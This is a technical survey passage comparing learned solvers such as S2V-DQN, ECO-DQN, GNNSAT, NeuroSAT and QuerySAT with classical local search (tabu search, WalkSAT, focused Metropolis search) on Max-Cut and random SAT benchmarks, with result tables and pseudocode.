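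### S2V-DQN and moves that cannot be undone

ECO-DQN builds on S2V-DQN, which Dai, Khalil and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning Combinatorial Optimization Algorithms over Graphs*. S2V-DQN works like a constructive greedy algorithm with a learned scoring rule. All nodes start in one group. A graph neural network scores each node, the program moves the highest-scoring node to the other group, and the network scores the remaining nodes again. The program stops when no move would enlarge the cut.

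The score is a prediction. Each move earns a reward equal to the change in the cut, and the network tries to predict the total reward from this move until the end of the run. During training, the program makes n moves, adds up their rewards r₁ to rₙ, and adjusts the network so that its earlier prediction comes closer to

r₁ + … + rₙ + (the highest score available after those moves)

This method, called Q-learning, lets the network choose a move that gains little now but leads to a larger cut later, which a greedy rule cannot do. But once a node has changed groups, it can never go back. On the six-node graph from the first section, moving both hubs makes the five-edge cut unreachable, because that cut requires the hubs to be in different groups.

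Dai and colleagues compared S2V-DQN with a greedy search, semidefinite programming and a pointer network. On ten small graphs from physics, each with 125 nodes and edge weights of 1, 0 or −1, its cuts averaged about 98% of the best known value. The greedy search reached about 78% and semidefinite programming about 53%. Goemans and Williamson's 88% guarantee for semidefinite programming does not cover negative weights. None of the methods compared with S2V-DQN could escape a local optimum, so the results show only that it beat some weak methods.

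### ECO-DQN and its seven features

Barrett, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Exploratory Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, kept the Q-learning but allowed the program to flip any node at any time. ECO-DQN starts from a random split, makes 2n flips on a graph of n nodes, and returns the best cut it has seen. Before every flip, its network receives seven numbers for each node:

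1. the group that the node is in
2. the change in the cut if the node flips now
3. the number of steps since the node last flipped
4. the difference in value between the current cut and the best one so far
5. the distance between the current split and the best one so far
6. the number of flips that would enlarge the cut
7. the number of steps left

The first three can differ from node to node, while the other four describe the whole search and are the same for every node.

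ECO-DQN receives a reward when it finds a cut larger than any earlier one, and a small bonus of 1/n when it reaches a local optimum it has not reached before. Flips that shrink the cut carry no penalty, so the agent can learn to pass through worse cuts on the way to better ones. Barrett and colleagues found that the trained agent regularly does so.

On Erdős-Rényi graphs of 200 nodes, a single run of ECO-DQN averaged 98% of the best known cut, compared with 95% for S2V-DQN. On Barabási-Albert graphs of the same size, ECO-DQN averaged 93% and S2V-DQN 94%. Unlike S2V-DQN, ECO-DQN can run repeatedly from different random splits, and Barrett and colleagues usually kept the best of 50 runs.

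They also noticed something awkward for S2V-DQN. A greedy search that can flip nodes back, with 50 random starts, beat it without any training.

### Tabu search

The second and third features are exactly what tabu search uses. It needs one setting, the tenure γ, which is the number of steps for which a node must stay put after a flip:

```
S ← a random split of the nodes
best ← S
repeat for a fixed number of steps:
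    v ← the node whose flip gives the largest cut,
        among nodes not flipped in the last γ steps
    flip v in S
    if S has a larger cut than best:
        best ← S
return best
```

Suppose the search is at the local optimum of the six-node graph, with both hubs on the left, and moves U to the right. Flipping a, b or U would then increase the cut by one edge. With a tenure of γ = 0, the search may move U back, and it can repeat this many times. With γ = 1, it cannot move U on the next step, so it moves a and then b, which completes the cut of five edges.

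A long tenure can leave the search with no choice of move. With γ = 5 on six nodes, only one node is free to move after the first five flips. The best tenure depends on the graph. In their later benchmark, Nath and Kuhnle used a tenure of 10 for random graphs of 200 nodes and tenures of 30 to 100 for larger graphs.

### Replacing the network with a linear formula

Nath and Kuhnle call their simplified version of ECO-DQN SoftTabu. It keeps only the two features that tabu search uses, and it replaces the graph neural network with linear regression. Its score for a node amounts to

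w₁ × (change in the cut) + w₂ × (steps since the last flip)

plus a constant that does not affect the choice. Q-learning sets the weights, with the same kinds of reward as in ECO-DQN. By the layer sizes that Barrett and colleagues give, ECO-DQN's network has roughly 58,000 parameters.

The formula replaces the strict ban of tabu search with a trade-off. If w₁ is 20 times w₂, for example, one extra edge in the cut counts as much as 20 more steps of waiting. A node that has just flipped can flip again immediately only if the gain is large enough.

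### Results on graphs of up to 200 nodes

Nath and Kuhnle first tested on the graphs that Barrett and colleagues had published. Every solver except S2V-DQN had 50 random starts. The ratios below are averages over 100 graphs, relative to the best known cut:

| Graphs | Reversible greedy | Tabu search | S2V-DQN | ECO-DQN | SoftTabu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős-Rényi, 20 nodes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
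| Erdős-Rényi, 100 nodes | 0.978 | 1.000 | 0.924 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Erdős-Rényi, 200 nodes | 0.961 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Barabási-Albert, 100 nodes | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Barabási-Albert, 200 nodes | 0.914 | 0.983 | 0.926 | 0.979 | 0.984 |

Reversible greedy beats S2V-DQN in nine of the ten settings Barrett and colleagues tested, all but the last row here. The comparison is a little unfair to S2V-DQN, because 50 greedy runs probably take longer in their code than one run of S2V-DQN. On graphs of 500 nodes, they measured about 1.4 milliseconds per greedy step and 6.6 for ECO-DQN, whose time per step is similar to S2V-DQN's. S2V-DQN's network has learned something useful, since a single greedy run that starts from an empty group and never undoes a move reaches only 0.86 on Erdős-Rényi graphs of 200 nodes. But what the network learned helps less than being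 able to flip nodes back and start again.

The table does little to distinguish ECO-DQN from SoftTabu and tabu search, since all three find the best known cut on almost every graph. Nath and Kuhnle acknowledge that these graphs may be too easy to reveal any benefit from the network. They also took solvers trained on Erdős-Rényi graphs of 40 nodes and tested them on Barabási-Albert graphs of 500 nodes. S2V-DQN's ratio fell to 0.74, while ECO-DQN reached 0.97 and SoftTabu 0.98. Tabu search reached 0.96, so a solver can do well on an unfamiliar type of graph without the network.

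### Results on Gset

Gset, which Schuetz and colleagues also used, provides harder tests. According to *Smoothing Binary Optimization* (2025), it has 71 graphs with 800 to 20,000 nodes. The three main types are random (Erdős-Rényi), toroidal and skewed. Toroidal graphs are grids whose opposite sides are joined, so every node has four neighbours. In skewed graphs, some nodes have many more neighbours than others.

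Barrett and colleagues had used only the random ones. Nath and Kuhnle added the other two types and gave each solver five random starts and 4n flips per start. The learned solvers had trained on Erdős-Rényi graphs of 200 nodes:

| Gset graphs | Nodes | Tabu search | S2V-DQN | ECO-DQN | SoftTabu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 800 | 0.989 | 0.950 | **0.990** | 0.984 |
| Toroidal | 800 | 0.951 | 0.919 | 0.984 | **0.988** |
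| Skewed | 800 | 0.960 | 0.752 | 0.940 | **0.973** |
| Random | 2,000 | 0.953 | 0.919 | **0.981** | 0.977 |
| Toroidal | 2,000 | 0.915 | 0.923 | 0.969 | **0.983** |
| Skewed | 2,000 | 0.949 | 0.694 | 0.864 | **0.965** |

ECO-DQN beats plain tabu search on the random and toroidal graphs, although its lead on the smaller random graphs is only 0.001. It loses to plain tabu search on the skewed graphs, by 8.5 percentage points at 2,000 nodes. SoftTabu leads on all the toroidal and skewed graphs, but ECO-DQN stays slightly ahead of it on the random graphs, the type ECO-DQN trained on.

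The tabu results depend heavily on settings. In a second table in the same paper, for solvers trained on skewed graphs, tabu search scores 0.978 instead of 0.953 on the random graphs with 2,000 nodes. Tabu search has no network to train, so the most likely reason is a different tenure. With the better score, ECO-DQN's lead on those graphs shrinks from 2.8 percentage points to 0.3. On the larger toroidal graphs, tabu search improves only from 0.915 to 0.937, which is still well below ECO-DQN.

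S2V-DQN may also be better than it appears in these results. On the physics graphs, both Barrett and colleagues and Nath and Kuhnle report a ratio of 0.928 for S2V-DQN, while the original paper's result corresponds to about 0.98. Barrett and colleagues say their version can reproduce the original result, so the difference probably comes from training on another type of graph. Even at 0.98, S2V-DQN would still trail ECO-DQN, SoftTabu and tabu search, which all solve these ten graphs perfectly.

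### Retraining on skewed graphs

ECO-DQN might have done poorly on skewed graphs because it had not been trained on them, so Nath and Kuhnle generated skewed graphs with 200 nodes and retrained it. Its ratio rose from 0.940 to 0.955 on the skewed Gset graphs with 800 nodes, and from 0.864 to 0.945 on those with 2,000. They describe the improvement as roughly 10 to 15%, but these increases are 1.6% and 9.4%.

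At 2,000 nodes, retraining removed about 60% of the shortfall, so the mismatch between training and test graphs had caused a large part of it. Retraining brought ECO-DQN almost level with tabu search, at 0.950, but not with SoftTabu, which had scored 0.965 after training on random graphs alone. The choice of training graphs made little difference to SoftTabu, which scored 0.968 after training on skewed ones. Retraining also lowered ECO-DQN's ratio on the larger random graphs from 0.981 to 0.969.

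Nath and Kuhnle also counted how often each node flipped during a run on graphs with 2,000 nodes. ECO-DQN often flipped the same few nodes, particularly on the skewed graph, and so explored little of the rest. SoftTabu spread its flips more evenly. After training on skewed graphs, ECO-DQN also spread its flips more widely and found better cuts.

The network receives the number of steps since each node's last flip, which is the information it needs to avoid this, but it has to learn how to use it. What it learns on random graphs of 200 nodes may not carry over to other graphs. Tabu search has a built-in rule against flipping a node again too soon. With a tenure of 50, no node can account for more than about 2% of the flips in a long run on any graph.

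### Where ECO-DQN's strength lies

SoftTabu changes both the features and the model. This complicates the comparison less than it seems to, because the features it drops would add almost nothing to a linear formula. Features 4 to 7 are the same for every node, so they would raise or lower all scores equally and could not change which node comes first. Feature 1 is also no use by itself, because swapping the names of the two groups leaves the cut unchanged.

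Unlike ECO-DQN's network, SoftTabu cannot combine features or look at a node's neighbours. The network could, for example, take more risks early in a run, or choose a flip because it opens up good flips nearby. This ability may explain ECO-DQN's lead of 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points over SoftTabu on the random Gset graphs. On the other graph types, ECO-DQN does worse than SoftTabu.

Most of ECO-DQN's strength seems to come from the local search around the network, which can flip any vertex more than once, records recent flips, and keeps the best cut from several random starts. An experiment by Barrett and colleagues supports this. When they kept the network but made the moves irreversible, or removed features 2 to 7, the results fell below those of S2V-DQN.

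Nath and Kuhnle found, however, that ECO-DQN and SoftTabu differ considerably in how often they choose the flip with the largest immediate gain, so the two solvers have learned different rules. Quite different policies can reach similar cuts when the surrounding search is good.

### MaxCutBench

Nath and Kuhnle extended this work into an open-source benchmark, first described in *A Benchmark for Maximum Cut* (2024). They reported that several learned solvers failed to beat a naive greedy algorithm, and that only ANYCSP consistently beat tabu search.

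The final version, *MaxCutBench* (Nath and Kuhnle, 2025), appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research. It runs 16 classical and learned algorithms through the same interface on a selection of hard instances. Its main conclusion is that classical local search can outperform several highly cited learned solvers, including S2V-DQN and ECO-DQN, in cut size, generalisation to other graphs, running time and scaling to larger graphs. Running time is new to this list. The abstract no longer mentions that one learned solver beat tabu search, though the claim about "several" solvers still allows for that exception.

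The final version also repeats the claim that replacing ECO-DQN's network with linear regression leaves its performance the same or improves it. In the 2023 results on random Gset graphs, however, the replacement slightly lowered the ratios, from 0.990 to 0.984 and from 0.981 to 0.977.

The findings on speed and scaling follow from how the solvers work. ECO-DQN runs its network over the whole graph before every flip. At the speed Barrett and colleagues measured on 500 nodes, 8,000 flips would take 53 seconds, and a 2,000-node graph would take longer because each step is slower. In tabu search, a flip changes the gains of only the flipped node and its neighbours. Finding the best of 2,000 gains 8,000 times takes about 16 million comparisons, which a compiled program can do in well under a second. Barrett and two colleagues addressed ECO-DQN's weakness in 2022 with a successor, ECORD, which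 runs the graph network once at the start and then chooses flips with a component that needs less computation.

### Later learned solvers on Gset

Several newer solvers do much better on Gset than S2V-DQN or PI-GNN. RLSolvers' *Benchmark*, the results page of a software project, includes MCPG and dREINFORCE, which use policy gradients. This form of reinforcement learning raises the probability of choices that led to good results. On seven Gset graphs, both solvers match or exceed the cuts listed for breakout local search, a classical method that descends to a local optimum, disturbs the solution and descends again. Three of the seven graphs show the pattern:

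| Graph | Nodes | Breakout local search | PI-GNN | MCPG | dREINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G22 | 2,000 | 13,359 | 13,181 | 13,359 | 13,359 |
| G55 | 5,000 | 10,294 | 10,138 | 10,296 | 10,298 |
| G70 | 10,000 | 9,541 | 9,421 | 9,578 | 9,586 |

The differences on G55 are tiny, but on G70 dREINFORCE cuts 45 more edges, or about 0.5%. These are good results for learned solvers but less clear evidence against local search, because the table gives no running times and MCPG also applies a local search to the cuts it samples. Some of the project's classical baselines also look weak. On its Barabási-Albert graphs with 1,000 nodes, simulated annealing cuts only 0.3% more edges than greedy, while a genetic algorithm cuts 6% more, which suggests the annealing was badly tuned.

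*A Scalable Lift-and-Project Differentiable Approach For the Maximum Cut Problem* (2025) compares new gradient-based methods with learned solvers and two general-purpose exact solvers, Gurobi and CP-SAT. On the paper's Gset graphs, the exact solvers found the largest cuts in the least time.

The most informative recent comparison gives running times alongside cut sizes. Soleymani, Karalias and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Parallel Oracles*, trained a network with 512 layers on random graphs of mixed types, without solved examples. It does not search step by step. For each graph it generates 1,000 cuts in parallel and keeps the best. They tested it on 35 unweighted Gset graphs with 800 to 10,000 nodes and measured how far each method fell short of the published results of breakout local search:

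| Method | Average shortfall | Time per graph |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 3.48% | less than 0.2 s |
| ANYCSP | 0.95% | more than 160 s |
| Network with 1,000 parallel cuts | 0.87% | 0.2 s |
| Breakout local search, short run | 0.22% | 1 s |
| Breakout local search, longer run | 0.14% | 10 s |

The network is more than 800 times faster than ANYCSP and finds slightly better cuts. On the graphs with at least 3,000 nodes, it also beats a one-second run of Gurobi, with a shortfall of 0.58% against Gurobi's 1.35%. But one second of breakout local search cuts the average shortfall to about a quarter of the network's. Soleymani and colleagues report breakout local search only at one and ten seconds, so their results do not show which method is better at 0.2 seconds.

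## Graph neural networks against WalkSAT and focused Metropolis search on SAT

Nath and Kuhnle also tested SoftTabu on SAT against GNNSAT, a neural network that chooses which variable a local search flips next. SoftTabu solved more of the random formulas in fewer steps, but the formulas had only 50 variables. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. On satisfiable 4-SAT formulas with up to 256 variables, a short local search called focused Metropolis search (FMS) solved 95%, while the better of two neural networks solved 67%.

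### WalkSAT and focused Metropolis search

Both algorithms start from a random assignment and flip one variable at a time until every clause holds or time runs out. They choose only among the variables of a clause that is currently unsatisfied. A variable's break count is the number of satisfied clauses that would become unsatisfied if it flipped. This is the version of WalkSAT in *Focused Local Search for Random 3-Satisfiability* (Seitz, Alava and Orponen, 2005):

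```
A ← a random assignment
while A leaves some clause unsatisfied:
    C ← a random unsatisfied clause
    if C has variables with a break count of 0:
        flip one of them at random
    otherwise, with probability p:
        flip a random variable of C
    otherwise:
        flip a variable of C with the lowest break count
```

The following formula has four variables and four clauses: "x or y", "not x or y", "not y or z" and "not y or w". Its clauses have only two literals each, which keeps the example short. Suppose that all variables start as false:

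| Values of x, y, z, w | Clause chosen | Break counts | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, F, F, F | x or y | x: 1, y: 2 | x, lowest count |
| T, F, F, F | not x or y | x: 1, y: 2 | y, at random |
| T, T, F, F | not y or z | y: 1, z: 0 | z, breaks nothing |
| T, T, T, F | not y or w | y: 1, w: 0 | w, breaks nothing |
| T, T, T, T | none left | | |

With p = 0, the random flip in the second row would never happen, and the search would flip x back and forth forever because y always has the higher break count.

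FMS replaces the break count with the acceptance rule of simulated annealing, at a fixed temperature:

```
A ← a random assignment
while A leaves some clause unsatisfied:
    C ← a random unsatisfied clause
    v ← a random variable of C
    D ← the change in the number of unsatisfied clauses if v flips
    if D ≤ 0: flip v
    otherwise: flip v with probability η^D
```

From the same starting point, FMS picks y half the time. Flipping y would raise the number of unsatisfied clauses from one to two, so at η = 0.36 FMS accepts the flip 36% of the time. FMS may then flip y straight back, since that lowers the number to one again, whereas WalkSAT goes directly to z or w.

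Ordinary simulated annealing can pick any variable. Restricting the choice to unsatisfied clauses helps because every solution differs from the current assignment in at least one variable of each such clause. Flipping a random variable from an unsatisfied clause with K literals therefore moves towards any given solution with probability at least 1/K. For K = 2 this probability is at least 1/2, and a purely random walk finds a solution in about n² flips for n variables. For K = 3 the lower bound is only 1/3, so the walk may drift away from the solution, and the algorithm needs further guidance.

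The performance of WalkSAT and FMS depends heavily on the amount of noise. Seitz and colleagues ran both algorithms on random 3-SAT formulas with 100,000 variables and measured the highest ratio of clauses to variables at which running time still grew linearly with the number of variables. For WalkSAT, this limit was about 4.1 at p = 0.45, above 4.2 at p = 0.57 and below 3.9 at p = 0.65. For FMS, it was 4.06 at η = 0.2, above 4.2 at η = 0.36 and 4.08 at η = 0.4. At η = 1, where FMS accepts every flip and becomes a random walk, the limit is about 2.7.

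### The satisfiability threshold and clusters of solutions

In a random K-SAT formula, each clause contains K different variables, and each is negated with probability 1/2. The main measure of difficulty is the ratio α of clauses to variables. A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 1 − 1/2^K, so a 3-SAT formula with N variables has on average

2^N × (7/8)^(αN) = [2 × (7/8)^α]^N

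solutions. The bracket falls below 1 at α ≈ 5.19, so almost all large formulas beyond that ratio are unsatisfiable. The true threshold is lower, because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions inflate the average. Calculations from statistical physics put it at 4.267 for 3-SAT and 9.931 for 4-SAT. Large random formulas below these ratios are almost always satisfiable.

Below the threshold, the solutions split into clusters, as large independent sets do. The split occurs at a ratio of about 3.86 for 3-SAT and 9.38 for 4-SAT. Above 9.547, a small number of clusters contain most of the 4-SAT solutions. *Walksat Stalls Well Below the Satisfiability Threshold* (Coja-Oghlan, Haqshenas and Hetterich, 2016) explains why clustering could make local search fail. Many clusters have frozen variables, which take the same value in every solution of the cluster, and a search that enters such a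 cluster has to set nearly all of them correctly at once.

They proved that, for large K, a simple form of WalkSAT fails at ratios above a constant times 2^K (ln K)²/K, even with an exponential number of flips, although formulas remain satisfiable up to about 2^K ln 2. But their version always flips a random variable of the chosen clause, and the theorem does not cover clauses as short as three or four literals. In the experiments by Seitz and colleagues, tuned WalkSAT and FMS both solved 3-SAT formulas well past the clustering point. This may be because some clusters have no frozen variables, and a solver needs to find only one solution.

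### NeuroSAT, QuerySAT and GNNSAT

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, trained NeuroSAT only to predict whether a formula is satisfiable, but it also learned to find solutions. The network keeps a vector for every literal and every clause. In each iteration, the clauses receive messages from their literals, and each literal then receives messages from its clauses and from its own negation. At the end, the network uses each literal's vector to compute a numerical vote on whether the formula is satisfiable.

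After training, the literals' vectors often revealed a satisfying assignment. Running NeuroSAT for more iterations also let it solve larger and harder formulas than those it had trained on. Selsam and colleagues acknowledged that it could not compete with the best SAT solvers.

A network can also train directly on the goal of satisfying clauses. Suppose that it gives each variable a value between 0 and 1, which we read as the probability that the variable is true. A clause then holds with probability

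V = 1 − (the product of the probabilities that its literals are false)

and the loss is the sum of −ln V over all clauses. For the clause "x or y" with both values at 0.5, V is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. Raising x to 0.9 lifts V to 0.95 and lowers the loss to 0.05. The total loss reaches zero only at a satisfying assignment, and the training needs no solved formulas.

QuerySAT, which Ozolins and colleagues developed as a successor to NeuroSAT, uses this loss during the search as well as in training. In every iteration it proposes values for the variables, computes the loss and its gradient, and feeds both back into the network. This lets it correct a poor proposal in the next iteration, whereas NeuroSAT gets no such feedback when solving a new formula.

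GNNSAT keeps the local search and learns only which variable to flip. Yolcu and Póczos (2019), in *Learning Local Search Heuristics for Boolean Satisfiability*, represent the formula as a graph of variables and clauses, with separate edge types for plain and negated variables. Before each flip, a two-layer graph neural network gives every variable a probability of being chosen, including variables that appear only in satisfied clauses. Half the time, the program instead flips a random variable from a random unsatisfied clause.

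Training uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise. An untrained network would almost never solve a hard formula and receive a reward, so Yolcu and Póczos began with formulas of five variables and increased the size in stages.

### GNNSAT against WalkSAT and SoftTabu

Yolcu and Póczos trained a separate GNNSAT network for each of five problem types: random 3-SAT, clique detection, vertex cover, graph colouring and dominating set. They tested each network on 50 satisfiable formulas, with 25 runs per formula and at most 750 flips per run. A formula counted as solved if the median run finished within the limit. Each network needed fewer flips than WalkSAT on the problem type it was trained on. The difference was small on random 3-SAT and dominating set, and much larger on vertex cover, where GNNSAT averaged 181 flips and WalkSAT 319. They stressed that GNNSAT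 took much longer to run, because it runs the network before every flip, and that they were not trying to build a practical solver.

The networks did badly on problem types they weren't trained on. The one trained on clique detection solved none of the random 3-SAT formulas, and the one trained on random 3-SAT solved none of the vertex cover formulas. WalkSAT solved at least 80% of the formulas of every type, using the same settings throughout.

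Nath and Kuhnle compared GNNSAT with SoftTabu, the two-input linear formula from the previous section, on four of the five types. The table gives the average number of steps and the share of formulas solved:

| Formulas | GNNSAT | WalkSAT, 2019 test | SoftTabu | WalkSAT, 2023 test | WalkSAT with tuned p, 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 3-SAT, 50 variables | 367 (84%) | 385 (80%) | 273 (96%) | 433 (78%) | 408 (82%) |
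| Clique detection | 116 (100%) | 237 (100%) | 126 (100%) | 239 (100%) | 202 (100%) |
| Graph colouring | 342 (88%) | 416 (80%) | 190 (99%) | 442 (80%) | 352 (89%) |
| Dominating set | 205 (100%) | 217 (100%) | 76 (100%) | 184 (100%) | 144 (100%) |

SoftTabu is far ahead on three types and slightly behind on clique detection, although its median there is lower, at 42 steps against 57. The comparison is indirect because Nath and Kuhnle copied the GNNSAT figures from the original paper and generated new formulas for SoftTabu. With the same noise setting, WalkSAT did slightly worse on the 2023 formulas than on the 2019 ones for random 3-SAT and colouring, so the new formulas were probably no easier. On dominating set it needed 15% fewer steps, which is far too small a difference to explain SoftTabu's lead.

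SoftTabu is itself a small learned model, so its results are evidence against the neural network, not against learning in general. The evidence for classical search is in the last column, where tuning one parameter brings WalkSAT close to GNNSAT on random 3-SAT and colouring and puts it ahead on dominating set. GNNSAT is clearly ahead only on clique detection.

Interian and Bernardini (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Heuristics for WalkSAT*, avoided copied figures by retraining GNNSAT with its published code. Their own solver, LearnWSAT, scores the variables of one unsatisfied clause with a linear formula based on the break count and on how recently each variable flipped. They trained both solvers on random 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables and tested them on 500 satisfiable formulas of each size, with ten tries of up to 10,000 flips:

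| Variables | LearnWSAT | GNNSAT | WalkSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 75 | 100% | 96.6% | 98% |
| 100 | 100% | 85.6% | 93% |
| 200 | 96.2% | 26% | 46.2% |

At 50 variables, GNNSAT and WalkSAT need almost the same number of flips, with medians of 352 and 356. GNNSAT falls behind as the formulas grow. One likely weakness is that its network receives only the current assignment, with no record of recent flips, whereas LearnWSAT and SoftTabu both have one.

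The WalkSAT in this comparison is also weak. As both papers describe it, it lacks the rule of always making a flip that breaks no clauses when one is available. At their setting of p = 1/2, if exactly one variable in a three-literal clause can be flipped without breaking other clauses, the search flips a different variable a third of the time. LearnWSAT learned a much lower noise level. Its formula also gives the break count by far the largest weight, about −20 compared with −1 to −3 for most of the others, so LearnWSAT works much like a well-tuned WalkSAT with a short memory.

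### Design of the 2026 benchmark

Skenderi and colleagues, including Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, who had earlier compared PI-GNN with greedy on independent sets, wanted formulas that are hard for known reasons. They generated random 3-SAT formulas with clause-to-variable ratios from 3 to 5 and random 4-SAT formulas with ratios from 8 to 10, in steps of 0.1. The main set has formulas with 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 variables, split into 168,000 training and 42,000 test formulas for 3-SAT and half as many of each for 4-SAT. A second, out-of-distribution test set has formulas with 512 to 16,384 variables.

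They trained one version of NeuroSAT to reproduce solutions from the exact solver CaDiCaL and another with the clause loss described above. The second did much better, probably because a satisfiable formula can have a huge number of solutions, and the first version was penalised for finding a different one from CaDiCaL's. The results below are for NeuroSAT and QuerySAT trained with the clause loss.

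Every solver could run longer on larger formulas. For a formula with N variables, the networks ran for 2N iterations. Annealing made 1,000N sweeps of N attempted flips each, and FMS made up to 100N sweeps. (One passage of the paper gives 1,000N for FMS, but the methods section gives 100N.) At 256 variables, FMS can therefore attempt about 6.6 million flips. A known theoretical barrier for networks of fixed depth does not apply here, because the number of iterations grows with N.

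The fifth solver was survey propagation, a method from statistical physics. The program passes warnings from clauses to variables about the values the clauses require, fixes the variable whose warnings most clearly favour one value, and repeats. Once no warnings remain, WalkSAT completes the assignment.

### Scores, thresholds and running times

The score is the percentage of satisfiable formulas that a solver solved:

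| Solver | 3-SAT, up to 256 variables | 4-SAT, up to 256 variables | 3-SAT, 512 and 1,024 variables | 4-SAT, 512 and 1,024 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 15.3% |
| QuerySAT | 92.4% | 66.6% | 89.6% | 60.0% |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8% | 82.6% | 95.3% | 81.3% |
| FMS | 99.98% | 95.2% | 99.8% | 98.6% |

FMS is the best solver in every column, and annealing beats both networks in every column. The networks were trained on formulas of the same sizes and ratios as those in the first two columns, so these columns are the fairest to them. Even there, QuerySAT failed on a third of the satisfiable 4-SAT formulas.

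Skenderi and colleagues counted a formula as satisfiable if any solver found a solution, including an extra FMS run with ten times as many steps, which found most of the solutions. The count therefore leaves out satisfiable formulas that no solver solved, which makes all the scores somewhat too high. This may be why FMS appears to improve on larger 4-SAT formulas. Adding the missing formulas would not change the ranking of FMS and the networks, because it would divide every score in a column by the same number.

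The algorithmic threshold is a better guide to large formulas. For each solver, Skenderi and colleagues plotted the share of formulas solved against the ratio, with one curve for each size. Below the threshold, the solver does better as formulas grow, and above it the solver does worse, so the curves should cross there. NeuroSAT's curves for 4-SAT did not allow a precise estimate, only an upper limit. The times in the table are averages over 400 formulas with 1,024 variables, at a ratio of 4.1 for 3-SAT and 9.4 for 4-SAT:

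| Solver | Threshold, 3-SAT | Threshold, 4-SAT | Time, 3-SAT | Time, 4-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 3.8 | at most about 8.1 | 14.6 s | 24.9 s |
| QuerySAT | 4.1 | 9.1 | 134.4 s | 322.5 s |
| Simulated annealing | 4.1 | 9.5 | 1.8 s | 13.0 s |
| Survey propagation | 4.2 | 9.7 | 2.6 s | 3.1 s |
| FMS | 4.2 | 9.8 | 1.8 s | 3.8 s |
| Limit of satisfiability | 4.267 | 9.931 | | |

QuerySAT took over 70 times as long as FMS on both kinds of formula, not counting training, which took 17 to 27 minutes per pass through the data. The only hardware listed for the SAT timings is a 32-core CPU workstation, so a GPU might shorten the networks' times considerably, but it would not change how many formulas they solve in 2N iterations.

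These thresholds also depend on how much time the solvers get. In a separate experiment on graph colouring with five colours, Skenderi and colleagues let FMS run until it found a solution. On graphs with an average degree of 12.5, the number of sweeps it needed levelled off as the graphs grew. At degree 13 the number grew almost in proportion to the number of nodes, and at 13.5 it grew faster than any polynomial. A solver would therefore have a lower threshold if its number of sweeps were fixed than if it grew with the size of the problem.

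### Why 3-SAT alone is misleading

QuerySAT looks competitive on 3-SAT, where its threshold equals that of annealing and is only 0.1 below that of FMS. On 4-SAT, its threshold is 0.4 below that of annealing and 0.7 below that of FMS. Its gap to FMS grows from about 2% on 3-SAT to 7% on 4-SAT.

Skenderi and colleagues explain that solutions split into clusters in a different way in 3-SAT than in 4-SAT, and that known algorithms can get very close to the satisfiability threshold only in 3-SAT. Independent sets on graphs of low and high degree show a similar difference. QuerySAT passes the clustering point in 3-SAT, but in 4-SAT it stops at 9.1 clauses per variable, short of the clustering point at 9.38. Annealing, survey propagation and FMS all pass the 4-SAT clustering point.

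The raw scores exaggerate the contrast a little because the 3-SAT test set is easier. Its formulas start at 70% of the satisfiability threshold, while the 4-SAT formulas start at 81%, so the 3-SAT set contains more formulas far from the threshold. The algorithmic thresholds show the same pattern and are not affected by this difference.

Most earlier studies of neural SAT solvers tested only 3-SAT, but Interian and Bernardini also tested 4-SAT. At 200 variables and a ratio of 9.75, LearnWSAT solved 68 of 100 formulas and WalkSAT solved none, although roughly half or more were satisfiable. WalkSAT still had p = 1/2 and no rule for flips that break no clauses. The result reflects these settings more than the limits of local search, because FMS, with a noise setting that Skenderi and colleagues took from earlier work on 4-SAT, has a threshold above that ratio.

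The results are similar for graph colouring, where the task is to colour the nodes of a random graph so that neighbours differ. Skenderi and colleagues tested rPI-GNN, a version of PI-GNN that feeds its output back into its input at each training step. On graphs with 512 and 1,024 nodes, it solved 70% of those colourable with three colours and 61% of those colourable with five. FMS solved 99% and 98%, and annealing solved 73% and 75%. QuerySAT solved about 22% of each, but its original code did not work on colouring problems, so the test used a reimplementation, which may partly explain the poor result.

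### Neural solvers outside the benchmark

NeuroSAT dates from 2018 and QuerySAT from 2022, so the benchmark does not show what newer networks can do. It leaves out LearnWSAT and ANYCSP, which has strong results on MAX-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. It also leaves out NeuroBack, which uses a network's predictions to guide an exact solver.

*Using deep learning to construct stochastic local search SAT solvers* (Kramer, Boes and Eisert, 2026) presents the most recent solver outside the benchmark. Its graph neural network runs only once per formula, which avoids GNNSAT's main computational burden. The network estimates how likely each variable is to be true. At every step, the local search uses these estimates to choose which variable to flip in an unsatisfied clause, favoring variables whose new value is likely according to the estimates.

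The estimates do not need to be very accurate to help. Kramer and colleagues analyse a family of 3-SAT formulas whose only solution sets every variable to false. In a typical unsatisfied clause, one variable has the wrong value and two have the right one. If the network gives "false" a probability of q for every variable, the search flips the wrong one with probability

q / (q + 2(1 − q)) = q / (2 − q)

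With no information, q is 1/2 and the search moves towards the solution with probability 1/3, so the running time is exponential. At q = 2/3 that probability is 1/2 and the expected running time grows at most as n², while above 2/3 it grows linearly.

The tests used random 3-SAT formulas with 100 to 300 variables and allowed up to a million steps. The network raised the share of formulas solved from 78.8% to 84.9% and cut the median number of steps from 450 to 97. Using the network's estimates only for the starting assignment also saved steps but solved no additional formulas. This is a discouraging sign for NLocalSAT, an earlier solver by Zhang and colleagues that uses a network only to choose the starting assignment.

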